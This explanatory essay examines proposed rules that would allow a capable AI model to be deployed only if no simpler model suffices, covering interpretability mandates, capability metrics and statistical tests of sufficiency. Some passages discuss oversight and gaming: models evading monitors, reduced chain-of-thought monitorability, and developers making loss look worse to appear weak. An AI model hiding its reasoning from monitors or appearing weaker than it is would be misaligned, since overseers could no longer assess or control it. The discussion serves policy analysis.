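# Requiring proof that no simpler model suffices before deploying a capable AI system

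## What the rule says and why it has been proposed

A sufficiency rule allows an organisation to deploy an AI model for a task only if no simpler model is good enough for that task. Under this rule, a hospital that wanted to use a large neural network to predict seizures would first have to show that a points score that fits on a card could not predict them well enough. The idea comes partly from the debate over algorithms in courts, banks and hospitals, and partly from researchers who worry about very advanced AI. European bank supervisors already apply a mild form of it.

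"Simpler" can mean two things, and the rule has a version for each. In the interpretability version, a simpler model is one that people can understand more easily. In the capability version, it is one that can do less.

The interpretability version compares interpretable models with black boxes. An interpretable model is one whose own calculations a person can follow, such as a short decision tree or a points score. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The capability version mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools over many steps. What a model can do depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tuning and tools that testers use to get its best performance. A small model that fails a task on a bare prompt may pass it with a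 few worked examples and a calculator, so a tester who makes little effort with the small model will tend to conclude that the large one is necessary.

### The rule as a formula

Let $M$ be the model that someone wants to deploy and $T$ the task. Let $C$ be the comparison set, meaning the simpler models that the developer must try first. Write $m \prec M$ when model $m$ ranks below $M$ on whatever scale the rule uses, $P_T(m)$ for how well $m$ performs the task, and $b$ for the performance bar, the level at which a simpler model counts as good enough. A developer may deploy $M$ for $T$ only if

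$$P_T(m) < b \quad \text{for every } m \in C \text{ with } m \prec M.$$

Somebody has to settle four things before this means anything in practice: the ranking, the bar, the search and the burden of proof.

The two versions of the rule differ in how they rank models. A regulator could rank models by how easily people can understand them, by size, by the computing power used to train them or by their scores on dangerous tasks, and these measures produce different rankings.

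The bar can be a fixed level set by the task, or it can depend on the capable model's performance. In the second case $b = P_T(M) - \delta$, where the margin $\delta$ is the largest loss of performance that the rule treats as negligible. If the capable model is right 91% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the bar is 90%. A decision tree that is right 90.2% of the time then blocks the capable model, and one that is right 89% of the time does not. With a fixed bar, the formula can permit deployment of a capable model that also misses the bar. This happens if the task requires 95%, the best simple model reaches 90% and the capable model reaches 92%. A rule with a fixed bar therefore needs a second clause, $P_T(M) \geq b$.

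The result also depends on which simpler models are compared. The condition covers "every" model in the comparison set, so an empty set satisfies it automatically, and a set of three weak models satisfies it almost as easily. The set could contain every simpler model that exists, every one that somebody could build, or only those the developer tried. Nobody can complete the check for the first two sets, and the third makes the requirement weakest. Even many failed attempts don't quite show that the capable model is necessary, though a single adequate simple model would show that it isn't.

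Because of that asymmetry, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under the same formula, an unfinished search keeps the model off the market if the developer must show that nothing simpler works, but lets it on if an objector must produce the simpler model. Drafters of nuclear and chemical law have also had to choose who bears that burden.

### Rudin's two proposals

The interpretability version comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considered a mandate that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019.

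Rudin objected to keeping the black box and adding a second model to explain it. She argued that an explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that one that always agreed would make the original redundant. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors, which US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin pointed out that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake (about 73%, if there are 130 independent entries). COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh this separately, but many may not know that the score omits it. She compared COMPAS with a list of three if-then rules that uses only age, sex and number of past offences. An algorithm called CORELS found the list in data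 from Broward County, Florida, where the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

Courts could switch to the free model without a mandate, but Rudin saw policy as the only way around the financial incentive to sell secret models. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model but has no obvious way to profit from three published rules, and when the secret model is wrong, the prisoner suffers the consequences. Under her mandate, the seller of a black box would be accountable if an equally accurate transparent model existed, and selling the black box anyway might count as false advertising. To replace the lost licence fees, she suggested paying the creators of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public.

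Her second, weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. They could still deploy the black box, but they would have to try interpretable methods first, and outsiders could judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the opacity. In the formula, the developer publishes $P_T(m)$ and nobody sets $b$.

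The mandate has a margin of zero, meaning that it blocks a black box only where an interpretable model does equally well, so it never reduces accuracy on the chosen measure. Its drawbacks are the effort of searching for an interpretable model and the products that companies decide not to build. Rudin conceded that a mandate applied too broadly could drive industry away from useful work. A zero margin also makes the rule easy to satisfy, because a black box that is better by a tenth of a percentage point is allowed. SE-ML's *Employ Interpretable Models When Possible*, a guideline for software engineers, goes further and recommends the interpretable model even when it performs slightly worse.

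In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a later statement for US regulators, Rudin proposed that they forbid black boxes for decisions that weigh heavily on a person's life unless no interpretable model of equal accuracy "can be constructed" for the job. Changing "exists" to "can be constructed" greatly widens the comparison, because a developer can look up which models exist, but what a skilled team could construct is a matter of opinion until the team has tried. The statement also narrows the rule to tabular data (the kind that fits in a spreadsheet) and uncertain outcomes, and lists bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions as the minimum it should cover. Rudin would exempt models that are 100% accurate and cases where people can easily check the result.

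Her case for the rule depends on the empirical claim that interpretable models perform as well as black boxes on data of this kind. She makes no such claim for language generation, and lists it with computer vision and speech recognition among the fields that benefit from very complex models. Her rule, as she scopes it, therefore does not apply to frontier models, and a sufficiency rule for them would need a different argument.

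### The minimality principle

One candidate is the "principle of minimality", or "principle of least everything", from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. It addresses only the situation where somebody is about to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities across most domains, and other groups will build their own within months. In this situation, every small increase in the first AGI's power brings a small increase in danger. The principle is that the first AGI should carry out only the least dangerous plan that stops the later ones from destroying the world.

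The "least dangerous" plan is the one that needs the least dangerous thinking from the machine, which may not be the plan with the fewest risky-looking physical steps. The same principle applies to the machine's internal workings. If a kind of thought is dangerous but occasionally necessary, designers should make it happen as rarely as possible. The standard example is a search for ways to reach a goal that draws on every field of knowledge at once. Routine work would use searches confined to one field. A search across all fields would need explicit permission, and operators would check its results before anything went ahead.

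Like Rudin's mandate, this principle is to choose, from the options that can do the job, the one that ranks lowest on some scale of danger. But it is advice to designers, and it doesn't specify a performance test, a set of systems to compare or anyone who must be convinced. Turning it into a deployment rule also means replacing "dangerous thinking", which no one can measure directly, with a measurable property such as general capability. The two don't always go together. A superb protein-folding model may never search outside its own field, while a mediocre general-purpose agent does so constantly. Ranking the agent as less dangerous because it scores lower on capability would reverse the principle.

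### Easier to check, or less able to do damage

Rudin favours simpler models because an interpretable model is easier to check. A judge can see which facts went into a score, and a doctor can notice that the score has missed something. The minimality principle is based on a different reason, which is that a less capable model can do less damage when it goes wrong or someone misuses it, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

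These reasons can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a lender trains a small neural network, with a few thousand weights (the numbers that training adjusts), to sort loan applications. It cannot write an email or run a program, and the worst it can do is sort applications badly. The capability version of the rule would therefore favor it over a frontier model prompted to do the same work. But nobody can tell from a few thousand interacting weights why it turned down a particular applicant, so the interpretability version would bar it wherever a points score sorted applicants equally well.

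Interpretability does not help in choosing between large language models. A model with a billion weights is, for practical purposes, as unreadable as one with a trillion, so someone who argues that a company should use the smaller one has to rely on the damage argument alone. In Rudin's cases, only the interpretability argument applies. COMPAS and the three-rule list are both weak systems, and either is dangerous because a court acts on the result, so limiting capability would not protect defendants.

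Either argument can also fail on its own. The checking argument fails if people who can read a model still don't catch its mistakes. The damage argument fails if the weaker model, when used for a task slightly beyond its abilities, makes more harmful mistakes than the stronger one would.

### Mild versions already in use

Several official texts contain part of the rule. The loosest is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021 and apply voluntarily. Its first principle, "proportionality and do no harm", says that the use of AI must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. This is a necessity test, but it does not rank models by simplicity or bar any from deployment.

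The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes an early stage at which an organisation studies the setting of a planned system. The findings are meant to inform an initial decision about "the need for an AI solution", followed by a go/no-go decision on designing, developing or deploying it. Commenting on a 2022 draft, the American Civil Liberties Union had asked for fuller guidance on whether to build AI systems at all, including how to consider alternatives without AI. NIST's suggested actions include some advice of this kind. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* summarises them as saying that organisations should set up processes for considering non-automated, semi-automated or other procedural alternatives. This advice compares more automation with less, and does not encourage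 a team that has decided it needs AI to choose a smaller or more readable model. NIST is now revising the framework.

Bank supervision comes much closer to the formula. Large European banks may use their own statistical models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and the estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold. Most of these models are forms of regression, a traditional and fairly readable technique. EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), a report from the European Banking Authority, recommends that banks avoid complexity that is "not justified by a significant improvement in the predictive capacities". Specifically, they should avoid:

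- an excessive number of explanatory variables, or variables that add no significant predictive information;
- unstructured data, where more conventional data predicts about as well;
- "overly complex modelling choices if simpler approaches yielding similar results are available".

The last item is an advisory sufficiency rule. Its comparison set is whatever approaches are available, and its margin is above zero because a simpler approach need only produce similar results to be preferred. The EBA does not quantify "similar" or "significant". As far as the record shows, the advice still stands. *The evolving European credit risk regulatory landscape after CRR3*, a 2026 presentation by Cornaglia, a regulatory specialist at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, reports that in 2025 the EBA compared its rules with the EU's AI Act and saw no immediate need to change its guidelines.

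Some banks also told the EBA that they build machine-learning models, or intend to, only as challengers to test the model they use. Under any rule that compares a simple model with a more capable one, someone has to build the capable model to find out how far the simple one falls short. The banks' approach does this without deploying the capable model. Rudin likewise accepts black boxes as a way to find out what level of performance is possible.

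The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has more power to insist. In July 2025 it published a revised guide to internal models (ECB, 2025) with a new section on machine learning, meant to ensure that such models are adequately explainable and "that their performance justifies their complexity". According to *Argo* (2025), published by the consultancy iason, a bank must show that any added complexity is justified by better performance, and validation staff independent of the model's developers must assess whether it is. The ECB kept these expectations when it updated the guide in June 2026, as Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026) records.

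A bank needs the ECB's approval before it can use an internal model to calculate its capital requirements, so the developer has to make its case before deployment. If the ECB refuses, the bank can go on lending and either return to a plainer model or use the standardised approach set out in regulation. In June 2024, the standardised approach already covered about 40% of the large banks' risk-weighted credit exposures.

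## How to rank models as simpler or less capable

European bank supervisors can ask for the simpler model without defining "simpler" because most of the models they approve are regressions. A regression with eight variables is clearly simpler than the same regression with eighty. To compare models of different kinds, or two large language models, someone has to choose a scale. There are about eight serious candidates, but each puts some pairs of models in the wrong order, and they often rank the same models differently.

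### Readability

The interpretability version of the rule usually ranks models by sparsity, which means counting the parts a person has to follow, such as the variables in a points score or the leaves (end points) of a decision tree. Sparsity works well within one kind of model but less well across kinds, because which model is simpler depends on what the reader wants to do with it. For example, a clerk using a tree with twelve leaves answers about four yes-or-no questions, while a points score with nine variables takes nine entries and a sum. But if an applicant asks what would happen if she paid off one debt, the points score gives the answer in one line, while the tree may send her down a different branch.

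Ranking models by sparsity also fails when a model has few parts but those parts are obscure. A score with three inputs looks simpler than one with nine, but if one of the three is a "risk index" that a neural network computed from bank statements, nobody can follow how the score was reached. A rule that uses sparsity therefore has to cover how the inputs are computed as well.

### Size and training compute

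For the capability version, the most obvious scale is the number of parameters, or weights. Even in elementary mathematics this can be a bad guide to what a model can do. The classifier $\operatorname{sign}(\sin(\omega x))$ has a single adjustable number, $\omega$, yet there are sets of points, as large as anyone likes, that it can divide into two groups in every possible way. Language models are better behaved, and within one family and year the bigger model is usually the better one. Across years the ranking breaks down. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected scores for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the size needed to average 35% on six standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. At that rate a new model with 7 billion weights does as well as a year-old one with 70 billion. (Puri notes that developers may have tuned some models to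 the tests.)

Regulators have mostly preferred training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. For a standard language model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), it is roughly $6ND$. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and laws in California and New York use $10^{26}$ to define frontier models. The choice has a good empirical basis. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as developers increase its size, data and compute.

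That curve holds for a given training method, and training methods keep improving. If they become three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer needs only $10^{25}$ operations to do what once took $9 \times 10^{25}$. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

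Measuring capability by training compute causes more trouble for a sufficiency rule than for a threshold. A threshold only fails to cover a strong new model trained with little compute. A sufficiency rule would rank that model as simpler, so if it can do the job, the rule would block an older, weaker model that took more compute to train.

Models at the bottom of the scale can also do harm. Puri, of the research institute RAND, simulated known disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns to estimate the computing power one person would need to repeat them with models of under 30 billion weights. Ten V100s, older Nvidia chips that cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri also cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion weights were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. The simulation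 is weaker evidence than the experiment because it assumes that models of this size are good enough to run the campaigns, which Puri concedes nobody has fully shown. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't help much. Puri found that ordinary uses such as spam detection and call transcription need more compute than any of the campaigns, so a tightening limit would block those uses before it stopped the campaigns.

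### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well they do it. If the model gives probability $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ to each token $x_t$ that actually comes next, then over $T$ tokens

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{\ell}.$$

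$\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes it as average surprisal, in bits. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to four successive tokens in a text. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, so the loss is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4, which means the average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better, and it means that a program could use the model's predictions to store the text in fewer bits. For this reason, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor.

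Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. According to 机器之心's summary of his case, perplexity captures broad ability in one number, does not max out as benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026)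 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal would limit the capability of all frontier models and does not address whether a simpler model would suffice for a task, but a rule requiring proof that none would could use the same scale to rank models.

OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models with the essay, measured on company code held out of training. They run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. These are logarithms of perplexity, since perplexity itself cannot fall below 1. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

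*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged: perplexity is hard to compare across companies, has no direct link to tests that someone could act on, leaves out advances made after pretraining, and has an unknown lower limit. Comparison is hard partly because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 1,000 bits to encode the same passage, but one splits it into 500 tokens and the other into 250. They predict the passage equally well, but the first has a loss of 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4, while the second has a loss of 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 16. Dividing the number of bits by characters instead of tokens fixes this. Results also depend on the test text, though Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared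 set.

Kaplan answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and named three drawbacks of using it for limits. The one that matters most for ranking is that loss does not register reinforcement learning at all. His evidence compares OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report the figures:

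| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but their capability scores differ by more than 15 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses are also about the same, and attributes much of o3's 22-point lead to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

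According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. The capability version of a sufficiency rule needs an upper bound. Its reason for choosing a low-ranking model is that the model supposedly cannot do much, and a poor loss gives no assurance of that.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much the omission matters over time, using 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the public index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open models were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%) would have continued under a cap on perplexity. Ivanov doubts that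 the figure applies neatly to closed frontier models, particularly if a real cap pushed companies to put all their effort into later training. The figure is still enough to rule out comparing models from different years by perplexity alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, although they were released almost three years apart.

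Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Changing the last phase of pretraining or adding a second training objective can raise the measured loss without harming the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to look weak on a composite index. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives probability zero to something that happens, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that model, but they might struggle to tell whether a developer chose an unusual training objective to raise the loss or for a legitimate reason.

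The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a composite score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the numbers. Larsen and colleagues share several of his worries but would still welcome a perplexity limit as one part of a wider regime, because an imperfect standard can be amended once it exists.

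Kaplan is right that loss misranks overall capability, but loss may be better than his index for ranking models by how hard they are to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that models with lower base perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. People monitor today's models partly by reading that reasoning, so a model that needs less of it is harder to monitor. This could be a reason to rank GPT-4.5 as less simple than o3, even though o3 can do more. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts that lower loss brings this risk but expects the models used as monitors to improve as well.

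### Composite scores and time horizons

A composite score covers the finished model, including whatever it gained from reinforcement learning. The research organisation Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. In outline, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

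$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting the formula to many results produces one number, $C_m$, for each model.

The formula treats every ability as a measure of the same underlying quantity. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at medicine can get the same $C_m$ as one that is middling at both, so the index wouldn't show a hospital which is better at medicine. The score also depends on whose benchmarks are used. A set of notes titled *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. 机器之心 adds that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration.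 This doesn't undermine Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models with one another, but a regulator should hesitate before using the index to rank a Claude model against a GPT model.

METR's time horizon measures capability in hours. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, gives the example of a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, meaning the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person that long, though it may finish them much faster.

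The unit is easy to understand, and for agents it relates directly to how much they might do before anyone checks. But the ranking of two models can change with the success rate chosen. METR models the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that falls as tasks get longer, and the curve is steeper for some models than for others. For example, agent A might have a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a shallow curve, while agent B has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a steep one. With plausible slopes, A would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 48 minutes, and B on tasks of up to about 69 minutes, so B would rank as more capable at that success rate.

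*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* also objects that the short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones require specialised knowledge as well. If so, the horizon mixes endurance with expertise in programming and machine learning, as the essay argues, and a patient agent with little technical knowledge would rank too low.

### Breadth and dangerous abilities

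The remaining two scales come closer to what worries people about capable models. Breadth is the number of different tasks a model can do acceptably. It ranks a protein-folding model below a mediocre general-purpose agent, as the minimality principle would. But the count depends on how tasks are divided. A translation model is narrow if translation counts as one task, but very broad if each pair of languages counts separately. Breadth also ranks a model that can only design poisons among the simplest.

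Testing for specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or evading monitors, avoids that mistake. It fits the damage argument best because it ranks models by the damage they could do. But testers find only the abilities that someone thought to test for, and only if they elicit them well. The tests also score each ability separately, which may not produce a single ranking, because one model can be worse than another at hacking but better at persuasion.

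### Ranking the whole system

All of these scales can mislead if they rank the bare model, because tools, further training and extra computing at the time of use all change what it can do. For example, GPT-4.5 got its lower loss from being larger. The o1 model has a weaker base, but it has reinforcement learning and time to reason before answering, and it outscores GPT-4.5 by 5.5 points.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose a small model solves a programming problem 30% of the time and a large one 70% of the time. If the small model gets five independent attempts and an automatic test picks out any correct one, it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, about 83%. Assuming independence is optimistic because models tend to repeat their mistakes, and many tasks have no such test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some indirect evidence that evaluation conditions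 matter. Progress sped up on three of its four measures. The exception was a benchmark that allows five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such restricted conditions.

The ranking should therefore treat each model together with its tools, fine-tuning and computing budget as one system. A developer who shows that a small model suffices when it has a command line and a thousand attempts must also rank it with those resources, and the resulting system may no longer be the less capable one.

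### When neither model is simpler

Since no single scale is adequate, a careful drafter may want to use two. The natural definition is that one model is simpler than another if it ranks no higher on either scale and lower on at least one. Take loss and Anthropic's index, and count a higher loss and a lower score as simpler:

- GPT-4o (0.904, 127) is simpler than o3 (0.902, 149) on both scales.
- GPT-4o is also simpler than GPT-4.5 (0.876, 137) on both.
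- o3 is simpler than GPT-4.5 by loss, and GPT-4.5 is simpler than o3 by score, so neither is simpler than the other.

This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs of models have no ranking. If GPT-4o is good enough for a task, the sufficiency rule blocks both o3 and GPT-4.5. If GPT-4o fails and the other two pass, both are minimal sufficient models, meaning that each can do the task and no simpler model can. The rule's formula permits both. A stricter rule might block any model if a sufficient rival ranks lower on even one scale, but it would then block both o3 and GPT-4.5, and nobody could deploy any model for the task.

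Adding scales weakens the rule, because it can leave fewer simpler models for the proof to rule out. If $k$ scales ranked models independently, the chance that one of two given models ranked lower on every scale would be $2^{1-k}$, which is a half for two scales and one in sixteen for five. Real scales agree more often than that, but each new one can only remove comparisons between models that already differ.

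The rule needs a way to choose among minimal models. The developer could pick, which is easy to administer but leaves the choice to the party with the strongest commercial interest in it. The rule could instead combine the scales into a weighted total, but someone would have to decide how many index points a hundredth of a unit of loss is worth, and experiments can't settle that. A third option is to name one scale, based on the danger in that deployment, that decides whenever the scales conflict. For an agent whose safety depends on people reading its reasoning, the deciding scale could be how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning, which might favour o3. For a system that strangers could use for fraud or hacking, it would be the scores on those abilities. The drafters should name the scale before the tests begin, because a developer who already has the results can pick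 the scale on which its own model looks simpler.

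## How good a simpler model has to be

Once drafters have settled which models count as simpler, they have to decide how well one of those models must do the job for the rule to block deployment of the capable one. Both versions of the rule need this threshold, which can be absolute or relative.

### Absolute and relative bars

An absolute bar is the level of performance the task needs. A company that uses AI to sort its incoming email might decide that 88% correct is enough, because staff can redirect the rest by lunchtime. A small model that gets 90% right is then good enough, even if a frontier model gets 92% and next year's gets 97%. The company can confirm that the small model is good enough without testing a frontier model.

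But many tasks have no obvious level of performance that counts as good enough. A hospital would always prefer a better seizure prediction, and nobody knows at what accuracy further improvement stops being useful. Whoever sets the required level may therefore also be deciding which model gets used. If the email company had required 91%, the small model would have failed.

A relative bar is the capable model's performance minus a margin. Nobody has to say what the task needs, but the bar rises whenever the capable models improve. With a margin of three points, the bar is 89% this year, when the capable model scores 92%, and 94% next year, when a new one scores 97%. The small model meets the first bar but not the second, although neither it nor the emails have changed.

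A margin in percentage points can also allow more failures than it seems to. If the original model succeeds 92% of the time, a five-point margin lets the failure rate rise from 8% to 13%, about 60% more failures. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the same margin lets the rate rise from 1% to 6%, six times as many. Losses can also build up if each replacement becomes the standard for the next. After three replacements with a three-point margin, performance could be nine points lower without any single step breaking the rule. Drafters can prevent this by always comparing with the original model.

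With a margin of zero, a simpler model almost never passes. One reason is that developers usually tune the capable model on the measure the rule uses, which puts other models at a disadvantage. Another is that no test can show that two models are exactly equal. Suppose the rule requires evidence that the simpler model is at least as good, from a test that wrongly passes a worse model no more than 5% of the time. A simpler model that is exactly as good will then pass only about 5% of the time, however many tasks the test includes. If it is very slightly worse, its chance of passing falls towards zero as tasks are added. It can pass reliably only if it is better, and then the developer would probably have chosen it without a rule. The effect of Rudin's zero-margin mandate therefore depends in practice on how strictly a regulator reads "the same level of performance".

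### Testing whether a model is close enough

The standard statistical method for a relative bar with a margin above zero is a non-inferiority test. Drug companies use it to show that a new medicine, perhaps one with fewer side effects, is not much worse than the existing treatment. The test starts by assuming that the new medicine is worse by at least the margin, and the medicine passes only if the data make that implausible.

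Suppose testers give each model $n$ tasks. Let $\hat p_M$ be the capable model's measured success rate and $\hat p_m$ the simpler model's. The simpler model passes if

$$(\hat p_m - \hat p_M) - z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_m(1-\hat p_m) + \hat p_M(1-\hat p_M)}{n}} > -\delta.$$

The left side is the lowest plausible value of the difference between the models, and $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable chance of passing a model that is too weak. For a one-sided error rate of 5%, $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645.

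Before starting, testers can estimate how many tasks they need. If the true success rates are $p_M$ and $p_m$, and the testers want a probability $1-\beta$ (the power) of recognising an adequate model, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_M(1-p_M) + p_m(1-p_m)\,]}{(\delta - (p_M - p_m))^2}$$

tasks. For 80% power, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842.

If a frontier model succeeds on 92% of tasks and a small one on 90%, testers need about 1,120 tasks per model to show that the small model is within five points, and about 10,100 to show that it is within three. The number rises ninefold because it depends on the inverse square of the gap between the margin and the true difference, and that gap shrinks from three points to one. Testing against a fixed bar takes less work. Showing that the small model beats 87% takes about 620 tasks by the same calculation, and the frontier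 model doesn't need to be tested.

Many evaluations are far smaller than this. If the frontier model scores 92% and the small model scores 90% on 100 tasks each, the interval for the difference runs from about −8.7 to +4.7 points. The small model could be much worse than the frontier model or noticeably better, so the test doesn't show which is better.

Testers can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every model, and shared failures cancel out in the comparison. Only tasks on which one model succeeds and the other fails add noise. If $q$ is the share of such tasks and $d$ is the difference in success rates, $q - d^2$ replaces the expression in square brackets. In the example, the small model fails on 10% of tasks and the frontier model on 8%. If both fail on the same 6%, the small model fails alone on 4% and the frontier model on 2%, so $q$ is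 6%. Testers now need about 410 shared tasks for the five-point margin and 3,700 for the three-point margin. With 100 shared tasks, the interval narrows to between −6.0 and +2.0, so testers still can't show that the small model is within five points.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent of one another and resemble the real work. Testers learn much less from ten variations on one spreadsheet problem than from ten different problems, so a benchmark with 1,000 questions may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones.

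### Sufficient, insufficient or undetermined

A test against a relative bar can end in three ways. If the whole interval for the difference lies above $-\delta$, the testers have shown that the simpler model suffices. If the whole interval lies below $-\delta$, they have shown that it does not. If the interval includes $-\delta$, the result is undetermined.

The margin can decide which of these happens. With 10,100 tasks per model and the same scores as before, the interval runs from −2.7 to −1.3 points. The small model is sufficient if the margin is three points and insufficient if it is one. If the margin is two points, the result is undetermined, and a larger test is unlikely to help because the true difference equals the margin. The small model is worse than the frontier model beyond reasonable doubt in all three cases, including the one where it is sufficient.

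Failing to show that a model is sufficient does not show that it is insufficient. If the true rates are 92% and 90%, the 100-task test has only about an 18% chance of showing that the small model is within five points. Even the 1,120-task test would miss an adequate model one time in five. A developer could therefore use a truthful report of the 100-task result to reject an adequate model. A supporter of the small model could also misuse that result by claiming "no significant difference", when the data are compatible with a loss of more than eight points.

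Who loses when the result is undetermined depends on who bears the burden of proof.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

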